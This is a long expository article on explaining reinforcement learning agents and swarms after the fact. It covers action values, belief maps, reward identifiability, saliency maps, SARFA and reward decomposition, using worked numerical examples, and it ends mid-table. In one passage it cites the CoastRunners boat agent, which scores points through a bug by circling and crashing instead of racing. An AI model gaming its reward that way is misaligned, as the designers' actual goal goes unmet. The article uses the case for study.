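# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning agents and swarms after the fact

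## What it means to explain a learned or collective decision afterwards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score for what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts it until its actions produce a high total. Nobody tells the agent which action to take in each situation, so its designers may watch it steer a robot well and still be unable to say why it did one thing rather than another. Swarms, which are large groups of agents whose joint behaviour arises from many local interactions, pose a related problem. Engineers often write the rules for each member by hand, but they don't directly specify how the group behaves.

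Explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to recover the reasons for an agent's decisions, is fairly young. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace much of the interest to the explainable-AI project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers for a much longer survey with the same title and found that researchers still had no agreed way of sorting them.

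### A corridor with five cells

A small example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the vocabulary. Five cells form a column. The top and bottom cells are exits, and entering either one ends the run. The agent stands in one of the three cells between them (upper, middle or lower) and moves up or down at each step. Entering the bottom exit earns 1, and every other move earns 0. The agent's cell is the state, its move is the action, and the number it earns is the reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

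Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. This pushes the agent towards short routes. The quantity that most of the later argument turns on is the action value, or Q-value:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

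The formula gives the average sum of discounted rewards when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy π from then on. The 𝔼 stands for the average over whatever chance is involved.

Moving down from the lower cell gives an immediate reward of 1, so its value is 1. Moving down from the middle cell gives no immediate reward but puts the agent in the lower cell, where the best move has a value of 1, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. By the same reasoning, moving down from the upper cell has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving up from the middle cell takes the agent to the upper cell first, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Here are all six values for an agent that acts as well as possible after the first move, with two other discount factors for comparison.

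| Cell and move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Middle, up | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Middle, down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lower, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Lower, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent should go down from every cell. At γ = 0, only the reward on the next step counts, so no move has a higher value than another until the agent is next to the goal. At γ = 1, the two moves from the middle cell have equal value because both eventually lead to the goal. The agent's reason for going down from the middle cell therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of γ.

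A person can read a policy directly from a table of six numbers. Most interesting tasks have far too many states for a table, so engineers use a neural network to approximate the values or the policy. Milani and colleagues note that a person then needs a further step to understand what the agent is doing.

An agent's decisions are hard to explain partly because neural networks are opaque, even when they only label photographs. But an agent's action also changes what it faces next, whereas the label given to one photograph has no effect on which photograph follows. The move down from the upper cell earns nothing itself, and its whole justification lies two steps ahead. The move is worth 0.81 only if the agent keeps going down, so an explanation of it is partly an explanation of moves the agent has not yet made.

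*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists limited information and delayed consequences among the conditions under which agents decide. An agent in a maze may see only a door, and many places in the maze may have one just like it, so the agent needs some memory of what came before to act well. An explanation based only on the image in front of the agent when it decides will therefore miss part of what produced the move.

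### Several agents, and two meanings of "swarm"

Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents into one environment, where each has to take the others into account. Methods differ in what information the agents or a central controller can use, and when. In centralised execution, a controller with an overview coordinates every agent's actions, while in decentralised execution each agent acts on its local observations without a central controller. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), the most common arrangement uses central information during training and decentralised execution afterwards.

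Decisions are harder to explain when agents are trained with central information that they lack when they act. That information can include the other agents' policies or a shared estimate of how well the team is doing, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, and it usually comes from a simulator. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to wait at a doorway because a second robot often came through during training. A complete record of what the first robot observed on the day it waited may contain no trace of that reason. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) found in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most existing explanation methods deal with centralised learning and leave out the uncertainty that comes with agents acting separately.

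Swarm robotics takes decentralisation further. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes robots that cooperate on a task using only local sensing and communication, without central control or global knowledge. Similarly, an ant colony has no "brain" ant, as *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) puts it. The collective behaviour is emergent, which in the working definition of *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* means that nobody programmed in the overall pattern and that it is interesting by some observer's measure. The second condition makes emergence depend partly on the observer and the measure used.

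Boids, a classic simulation of flocking, uses only three simple rules. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) describes how each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards the average position of the birds nearby, and matches their average velocity. These hand-written rules make each bird's steps easy to understand, but they don't explain why the flock turned left at a particular moment, because the turn depended on where all the birds were. If each member runs a learned policy instead, its individual steps are hard to explain as well.

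People now also use "swarm", more loosely, for groups of language models. OpenAI's Swarm is a software framework in which language-model agents coordinate through written prompts. Rahman and colleagues used it to rebuild Boids with one prompt for each rule. Simulating three birds for five time steps over thirty trials took 1,350 prompts and roughly 300 times the computing time of the ordinary version. Each "agent" in their reconstruction is a prompt that applies one rule, rather than a bird. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) applies the term to language models that pool information, and treats the randomness in their output as critical. Others call any large population of language-model agents a swarm, whether or not its members follow simple local rules. The difference matters in practice because explanations of language-model agents have text to work from, whereas explanations of a robot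 swarm have positions and movements.

### What an explanation can be about

Someone who asks why the agent moved down from the middle cell may want to know what in the situation caused the move, which would be the agent's reading of its own position. Or they may want to know the purpose of the move, which would be to reach the reward two steps away. An explanation can easily answer one of these questions without answering the other. For example, a picture may correctly mark the important pixels on a screen without showing the purpose of the agent's action.

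With several agents, people also ask how much each one contributed. Suppose two agents share the corridor and receive a reward of 1 only if both reach the bottom. Removing either agent loses the whole reward, so simple subtraction credits each with 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value averages what each agent adds to every possible group, and credits each with a half. Researchers have used it to assess agents' contributions to a team's reward, according to *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Wrong credit also causes problems during training. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "lazy" agents, which received the wrong credit in training and so learned not to work towards the team's goal.

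The surveys classify explanations differently. Milani and colleagues distinguish explanations that point to features of the current state, those that point to the training experience or parts of the task (such as the reward) that led to the behaviour, and those that describe long-term behaviour. They cover only single-agent methods, so they do not address how much each agent contributed to a collective decision. Saulières classifies explanations by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. An accident inquiry usually needs an explanation of the action or the sequence, while someone deciding whether to deploy the agent has more use for an explanation of the policy.

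Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish models that people can understand as they are from models that need a post hoc explanation, one produced afterwards for a system whose design does not supply it. A short decision tree and the table of six values are both of the first kind. Among works that offer a readable policy, Saulières counted 54 that learn the policy in readable form from the start and 34 that train a readable surrogate model to imitate an opaque one. As Milani and colleagues point out, a weakness of the surrogate approach is that people read the imitation instead of the original policy.

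The most important distinction for judging explanations is between faithful ones, which report what actually produced the decision, and plausible ones, which sound right. Milani and colleagues discuss systems that learn from human-supplied explanations to describe an agent's behaviour in words, and they caution that the results may raise trust without being grounded in how the agent decides. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, which has to find the account clear or easy to understand. It seems reasonable to want an account that is both faithful and easy to understand, but there is no guarantee that one account can be both. For example, a printout of every weight in a network would be perfectly faithful but no use to anyone.

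### What the explainer has to work with

Whether someone can tell a faithful account from a merely plausible one depends on what they can examine. Suppose a second corridor has the same cells and moves as the first, but its bottom exit gives a reward of 0 and its top exit a reward of −1. Going down every time is still one of several best policies, but it now avoids a penalty instead of collecting a reward. Watching an agent always go down therefore isn't enough to determine which corridor it trained in.

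- Observed behaviour will not do it. The agent goes down in both cases.
- The ability to query the system means that the explainer can choose the situation and see what the agent does. In a large system this is powerful, since one can alter a single detail and look for a change in the action. Here it yields "down" in all three cells and settles nothing.
- Access to internal weights can settle it, if the agent stores action values. At γ = 0.9 the values for moving down are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the original corridor and 0, 0 and 0 in the other. Some learning methods adjust the policy directly, however, and an agent of that kind may hold no such values.
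- The training record, if somebody kept it, contains the rewards themselves.

The corridor example makes the third kind of access look more informative than it generally is. A value of 0.9 can mean a reward of 1 one step later or a reward of 0.9 right away, and researchers have proved results about how much of an agent's expected future its value function leaves out. Methods also differ in what they require. Those that Saulières calls model-agnostic treat the agent as a black box and work from its behaviour or from a surrogate, while model-specific methods depend on a particular type of policy.

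Language-model agents also produce a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons before it acts or answers. Developers can store it with the agent's inputs, actions and results in a record called a transcript. A chain of thought is output, so it counts as observed behaviour rather than a view of the model's internals, even though it reads like a statement of reasons. Its faithfulness needs testing, like that of any other account.

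Two properties of a system affect how much of this material exists and how useful it is. Autonomy here means how long the system acts without a human decision. An agent that asks permission at every cell leaves a record of a human choice for each move, while one that runs from the upper cell to the goal by itself leaves none. Adaptability is how much the system's behaviour changes with experience. *Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways this can happen: the agent's internal state changes with each new observation, and a learning algorithm may also update the policy, on a slower time scale. An agent with a memory can therefore adapt while its weights stay fixed. If the weights change too, the policy behind a decision may no longer exist when someone asks about it, unless somebody saved a copy. A system can be autonomous without being adaptable, such as a robot that runs unattended for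 months on a policy that never changes.

### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on how far people can reconstruct the reasons for a decision, and they support different conclusions. A proof can show that certain information is absent from, for example, an agent's action values, so no method can extract it from them, but only under the proof's assumptions. Demonstrating a method shows that it can produce an explanation that looks sensible on a few tasks, which is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Experiments that intervene give better evidence. If an explanation identifies an object on the screen as the cause of a move, removing the object should change the move.

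Studies with people measure whether an explanation helps readers predict what an agent will do, answer questions about it or notice its faults. They are the only way to learn whether an explanation is useful, though readers might also give a convincing falsehood high ratings for satisfaction. Research on trained teams and robot swarms examines who contributed what. When this research uses simulators, researchers can rerun the same scene without one of the agents, which is impossible with a real event. The investigation of a 2026 incident with about 1,200 agents provides evidence, from a single case, of what people can recover from the available records.

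## Proofs about what a trained agent no longer reveals

When an agent learns the value of an action, it averages over whatever followed that action in training and keeps only one number. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can then recover the agent's intended outcome if it was trained in the usual way. An intended outcome here means the future states that went into the value the agent learned for an action, and an agent can have one without having intentions as people do.

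### Two routes that both return 2

Their proof uses an agent that makes two decisions. The agent starts at a fork and goes left or right, which takes it to one of two junctions. There it goes left or right again, and the run ends. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1).

| Position and move | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start, left | 0 | 2 |
| Start, right | 0 | 2 |
| Left junction, left | 2 | 2 |
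| Left junction, right | 1 | 1 |
| Right junction, left | 1 | 1 |
| Right junction, right | 2 | 2 |

The agent can earn a total reward of 2 by going left twice or by going right twice. The value at the start is 2 either way, so nobody can tell from it which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that no post hoc explanation of this kind is guaranteed to be right, and they state the theorem for any environment with more than one optimal policy.

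The result is narrower than it sounds, because the proof gives the explainer a single number, the value of the starting position, while the agent's table holds six. Someone who has the whole table and knows where each move leads can work out most of what is missing. For example, if the agent goes left, it reaches the left junction, where left is worth 2 and right is worth 1, so it will go left again. The only thing they can't tell from the table is how the agent breaks the tie at the start, and a record of its first move would show that. The counterexample proves that no method working from the starting value alone succeeds in every environment, but it doesn't prove that every environment with a tie has the problem.

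A different example supports their conclusion better. Suppose a move ends the run at one of three exits, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent has learned a value of 1 for that move. In training, the move may have led to the middle exit every time, or to the two outer exits equally often. The agent's entire table is the same in both cases, and the example doesn't depend on a tie between policies. An accurate model of the environment shows how often the move leads to each exit, but this may differ from how often it did so in training.

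This is why running a policy forward doesn't fully answer the question: it shows only what will happen in the environment as it is. Yau and colleagues compared forward runs with learned expectations for two blackjack agents, in a hand where the player's cards total 7 and the dealer shows a 5. One agent had trained well, and the other had learned from a small, fixed replay buffer (a store of past experience). The poorly trained agent overestimated how often it would go bust if it took another card, so it stopped drawing early. A forward run deals cards at their true frequencies, so it would reproduce the early stopping without revealing the overestimate that caused it. Anyone trying to repair the agent or explain why it lost needs to know about that overestimate.

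The two can differ for other reasons. Some learning methods have systematic biases, and the environment may change after training. Yau and colleagues note that such changes are particularly common with several agents, because the others can change their behaviour. For example, the delivery robot learned to wait at a doorway for a second robot. If the second robot has since left the building, a forward run shows the first one waiting, but no other robot arrives.

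They also found a mismatch in cartpole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulation is deterministic, so the same start always produces the same run. But their agent saw positions and speeds only in coarse bins, so its expectations covered many futures that did not occur in the single forward run.

### A map learned alongside the values

Their remedy is to keep the missing information while the agent learns. For every state and action, the agent stores a belief map H, which records how often it expects to visit each state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The update for H copies the usual update for action values:

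$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,1_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,]$$

Here *s′* is the next state, *a\** is the action with the highest value there, and the learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. The symbol 1 with the subscript *s,a* is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and zeros elsewhere. So the first line adds up rewards and the second adds up visits.

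The five-cell corridor shows how the two updates agree. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and everything starting at zero, the agent moves down from the lower cell and earns a reward of 1. The value of that move rises to 0.1, and the move's map now holds 0.1 for "lower, down". In a later run, the agent moves down from the middle cell. The value of this move becomes 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.009, and its map holds 0.1 for "middle, down" and 0.009 for "lower, down". Multiplying each map entry by the reward for that move and adding the results gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.009 × 1 = 0.009, which equals the value.

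Yau and colleagues call a map consistent with the values when this always works, that is, when the inner product of the map and the list of rewards R equals the action value:

$$H(s,a) \cdot R = Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The proof is by induction. If both tables start at zero, the two sides start out equal. Each update then changes both sides by the same amount, so they stay equal throughout training. In the two-route chain, the maps for going left and going right differ even though both values are 2. Yau and colleagues found a case of this in Taxi, where the agent fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. The maps for the best and second-best actions showed two separate routes that were equally good.

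The guarantee holds only if the reward depends solely on the state and action, and both tables start at zero. In blackjack, the dealer's hand makes the payout uncertain, so meeting the first condition required separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. A neural network normally starts with random weights, so its values and its map are unrelated at the outset and the first step of the induction fails. The later steps would fail too, because one update to a network shifts its outputs for many states at once.

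A second network can still learn an approximate map, and Yau and colleagues judged the results for Taxi informative. But they warn that with a deep network the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and that in extreme cases people could hold the wrong party accountable. The size of the maps is also a problem. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so its table of values has 3,000 entries, while a full set of belief maps has 9 million.

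Because the map has to be learned alongside the values, it can't be recovered from the finished agent alone. But the updates depend only on the agent's experiences, their order, and a few settings, so someone who had saved all of these could replay the training of a table-based agent and build the map years later. The argument from values also doesn't settle whether a network's internal activity contains more than the values it outputs, and researchers have looked for plans there.

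### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An explainer without action values can use only the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from observed actions which reward they serve.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty: many different rewards make any given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every policy is then equally good. They proposed a heuristic that selects the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward but doesn't guarantee that the selected reward is the agent's actual one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

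Rewards that are far from constant can be just as hard to tell apart. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a way of changing rewards that never changes the optimal policy. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, with 0 for states that end the run. Then replace the reward *R* with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

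Each move adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Along any route the intermediate terms cancel, so the total for every route from a given state *s* is reduced by the same Φ(*s*), and the ranking of the routes stays the same.

If the upper, middle and lower cells of the corridor have potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 for moving up from the middle cell.

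| Cell and move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, up | 0 | −0.81 |
| Upper, down | 0 | 0 |
| Middle, up | 0 | −0.171 |
| Middle, down | 0 | 0 |
| Lower, up | 0 | −0.19 |
| Lower, down | 1 | 0 |

Penalties for going up replace the prize at the bottom. An agent should go down from every cell under either reward, so we can't tell the two rewards apart by watching it. The same was true of the earlier corridor with a penalty at the top exit.

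Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with rewards changed in this way makes the same updates as an agent with the original rewards and suitably adjusted starting values. For a broad class of policies, nobody can distinguish the two agents by their behaviour.

### Which ambiguities matter

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of each of several kinds. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use of the inferred reward if all the possible rewards lead to the same result.

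Exact action values leave little uncertainty about the reward when the environment is known. Subtracting the discounted value of the next cell from the value of a move gives the reward: 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for going down from the middle cell, and 1 − 0 = 1 from the lower one. Action values don't determine how an action's reward divides among the different states the action might lead to. A policy that takes better actions more often, without always taking the best, also leaves the potentials undetermined. An optimal policy is compatible with any change to the reward that preserves the best actions. Recorded runs of an optimal agent, which are usually all an accident inquiry would have, reveal even less because they put hardly any limit on the rewards in states the agent never visited.

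For most of these kinds of data, the ambiguity does no harm if the aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment, but it can matter in a different one. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that the "up" command moves the agent down and the "down" command moves it up. An agent rewarded for reaching the prize at the bottom should now press "up". But the penalties in the table could equally be for the "up" command itself, wherever it leads. An agent with that reward should keep pressing "down", and would leave by the top exit. In the original corridor, the two agents behave identically.

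Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, then even exact action values from one environment can leave the reward entirely unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in a second environment. This matters for explanation because people often ask what an agent would have done in different circumstances, and an inferred goal can fit all the recorded behavior but still give the wrong answer.

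An explainer who can vary the conditions can remove some of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. It shows that watching such an agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The rewired corridor is a similar test, but only if the agent can adjust to the new controls while keeping its old reward. A policy that no longer learns would press "down" whichever reward it had trained on. The result is therefore more useful for studying an agent that can plan or retrain than for explaining one past decision by a fixed policy.

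### Separating goals from errors

All of these results assume that the explainer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions, for example that it acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. An agent that always goes down the corridor therefore fits all of these descriptions:

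- It wants to reach the bottom exit and plans well.
- It wants nothing and has a fixed habit of going down.
- It likes each downward move for its own sake and never looks further ahead.
- It wants to stay away from the bottom exit and plans as badly as possible.

More observation can't decide between them, because they all predict the same behavior in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that choosing the simplest account, the usual response in science, doesn't work here either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. The fixed habit scores well on this measure, since a program that generates the policy needs only a small addition to turn it into a habit plus a reward of zero. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

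They also argue that the description people would regard as correct is longer than these. For a person, it has to spell out every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This is only a conjecture, and it has a gap, because a very long description can still be the shortest one that generates a complicated person's behaviour. If human behaviour comes from goals combined with biases, the shortest program for it might contain them, and the fixed habit would then be slightly longer because it adds something to that program.

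Another objection is that the argument would apply equally to physics. One could replace the laws of nature with a single law stating that everything happens exactly as it does, yet simplicity has served physicists well. The comparison is fair for prediction, and simplicity may be adequate for predicting what an agent will do. The problem lies in dividing correctly predicted behaviour into what the agent wanted and what it got wrong. The reversed goal also remains a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. A strict simplicity rule would favour the version with fewer minus signs, but a couple of symbols, whose length depends on the programming language, are poor grounds for deciding whether an agent wanted to reach a place or avoid it.

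Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an explainer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. They infer that people already share such assumptions when they judge one another. Anyone who tries to name an agent's goal from its behaviour presumably relies on them too.

With artificial agents, records can sometimes take the place of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course but went round in circles, crashing. It looks incompetent to someone who assumes that it wanted to win the race, but the scoring rule shows that it was collecting a high score through a bug. The blackjack agent that stops drawing early is harder to explain, because its behaviour fits an unusual dislike of losing just as well as a mistaken idea of the odds.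 If someone saved the payouts and the belief map during training, the payouts rule out the unusual dislike and the map shows the mistaken odds.

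## Methods that explain a single action

A belief map explains an action by the states an agent expects to visit after it, but someone has to build the map during training. Several other methods explain a single action, and some of them work on an agent that is already trained. The simplest ones look for the parts of the situation that the action depended on.

### Blurring parts of the screen

An agent that plays a video game receives an image and picks a move. To find out which parts of the image mattered, one can alter each part in turn and measure how much the agent's output changes. The results form a saliency map, which marks the parts that change the output most when altered. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) presents such maps for agents playing games from the Atari 2600, an early home console.

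The choice of alteration matters. A grey square hides part of the image, but it also adds edges and a colour that were not there before, and the network may react to those. Greydanus and colleagues therefore used a blur. A blurred ball is still on the screen, but its exact position is uncertain. For the image *I* at time *t* and a point (*i*, *j*), the altered image is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

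Here *A*(*I*) is a blurred copy of the whole image, and *M*(*i*, *j*) is a mask whose values are highest at the chosen point and near 0 far from it. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula blends the original image with the blurred copy, so the blur appears only around the point.

The network gives each possible move a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If π with the subscript *u* stands for the list of scores, the saliency of the point is

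$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

The first term uses all the images up to time *t*, and the second uses the same images with the last one blurred at (*i*, *j*). The formula squares the change in each move's score, adds the squares and halves the total. Greydanus and colleagues sampled every fifth point in each direction, which gives 256 altered copies of an 80 × 80 image. They made a second map in the same way from the agent's estimate of its future reward.

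In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the researchers' agent often won with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. The saliency map showed that, as the ball approached, blurring the agent's paddle affected the agent's output, but blurring the ball had very little effect. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent and the ball always behaved in the same way. From watching it play, they had supposed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

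That conclusion goes beyond what the map shows, because the agent's network has a memory and only the latest image was blurred. The agent could have tracked the ball through the earlier, sharp images and barely needed the last one. Changing the game itself is a better test of such interpretations, and other researchers have done this.

One can make these maps by feeding the agent altered images and reading its move scores, without seeing its weights or training record. The maps do not show which move a patch of the screen favoured, and they can mark patches that made no difference to the choice. For example, if an agent has three possible moves and a blur raises each score by 1, the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores, but the formula gives a saliency of ½ × 3 = 1.5.

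Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, object that saliency shows where a network focuses but not the reasoning behind its decision, so people fill in the reasoning themselves. Their system removes a whole object, such as another car, from the agent's observation and checks whether the decision changes. Users can also edit what the agent observed at earlier steps, which addresses the problem with memory. Such edits are presumably easier when observations are already lists of objects than when they are raw pixels.

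### What matters for the chosen move

A saliency map that adds up changes over all moves will include features that have little to do with the move being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it makes every white move worse.

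Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one piece at a time and computes two quantities. The first measures whether the removal hurts the chosen move *â* more than the others. It converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, and takes the drop in the share of the chosen move:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

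Here *s* is the original position and *s′* is the position without the piece. For the other quantity, SARFA sets the chosen move aside and converts the values of the remaining moves into shares in the same way. It then measures how far these shares shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 when nothing changes. The final score combines the two:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

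A piece gets a high score only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen move in particular, without changing how the other moves compare with each other. Suppose moves A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, so the agent plays A. The table uses invented values to show the effect of removing each of three pieces in turn.

| Piece removed | New values of A, B, C | Drop in value of A | Δp | K | SARFA score |
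|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

An earlier measure, the drop in the value of the chosen move, would mark the queen as important. SARFA gives it 0, because removing the queen lowers the value of all three moves equally. Removing the pawn doesn't change the value of A but greatly raises that of C. This changes the values of B and C relative to each other, which lowers the pawn's score from 0.59 to 0.48.

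Puri and colleagues regard a piece like this pawn as irrelevant to the chosen move, A. That is debatable, because without the pawn the agent would play C instead. An explanation of what A relies on may not need to mention the pawn, but an answer to "why not C?" does.

SARFA needs the agent's action values for altered situations but nothing from inside the network. Its scores depend on the units of reward, because doubling every reward changes the shares, and therefore the scores, without changing the best moves. Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with the pieces that three strong players had marked as important in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA agreed with the players better than two earlier methods did. This is good evidence that the maps look sensible to chess players, but weaker evidence that they show why the engine chose a move, since the engine may choose the same move as a strong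 player for reasons the player would not think of.

### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Neither kind of map says what a move is for. When a racing agent swerves, it may be heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle, and its action value mixes the two. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them apart by giving the agent a separate action value for each kind of reward *c*. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total:

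$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The parts have to be learned with some care. Each one predicts future rewards, so all of them must assume the same future behaviour. After a step that earns *r* of kind *c* and leads to state *s′*, the learning algorithm moves each part towards

$$r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

where *a*⁺ is the action with the highest total value in the new state. An earlier method let each part assume whichever next action was best for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. The agent stood right below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, whereas after any other move the gold part still counted on fetching the gold and the treasure part still counted on fetching the treasure. The agent never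 did either. With the shared next action, Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that every part converges to its correct value for an agent that stores its values in a table. They extended the method to neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the second action's value from the first's for each kind of reward. They call the result a reward difference explanation. The invented numbers below are for a spacecraft that is about to land and fires its main engine instead of doing nothing. The kinds of reward come from Lunar Lander, one of the tasks they used.

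| Kind of reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | −8 | −20 | +12 |
| Closeness to landing pad | −5 | −12 | +7 |
| Avoiding a crash | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Stable angle | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Main-engine fuel | −14 | −4 | −10 |
| Leg contact with ground | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Side-engine fuel | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | −27 | −35 | +8 |

Seven reasons are a lot to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of firing add up to 10 + 4 + 1 = 15. Low speed alone gives only 12, but low speed and closeness to the pad together give 12 + 7 = 19, so these two advantages form the explanation.

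The explanation also has to show why both advantages are necessary. Without the smaller one, an advantage of 12 remains, so the method selects the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 12. Fuel for the main engine accounts for 10, and lost leg contact brings the total to 14. The finished explanation is that the agent fires the main engine because lower speed and a shorter distance to the pad outweigh the fuel and the lost leg contact. It omits the other three of the seven reasons, including the crash.

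Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their real agents. Even close to the landing pad, the agents' decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, extra rewards that designers add to guide learning. The penalty for crashing, which was part of the actual task, hardly mattered. In one agent they also found large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, and they traced this error to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It would have been hard to notice from the total value alone.

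These explanations have a stronger claim to faithfulness than saliency maps, because the agent chooses by adding up the parts. However, someone must split the reward into meaningful kinds before training, because an ordinary trained agent holds only the total. The split also doesn't show when or where the rewards will come, and it would add nothing in the five-cell corridor, which has only one kind of reward. Saulières lists several later systems that combine reward decomposition with other methods, including explanations of the whole policy.

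### Splitting the value by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) divides the action value by time step instead. In its example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two moves have similar values but lead to very different rewards.

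| Move | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Total |
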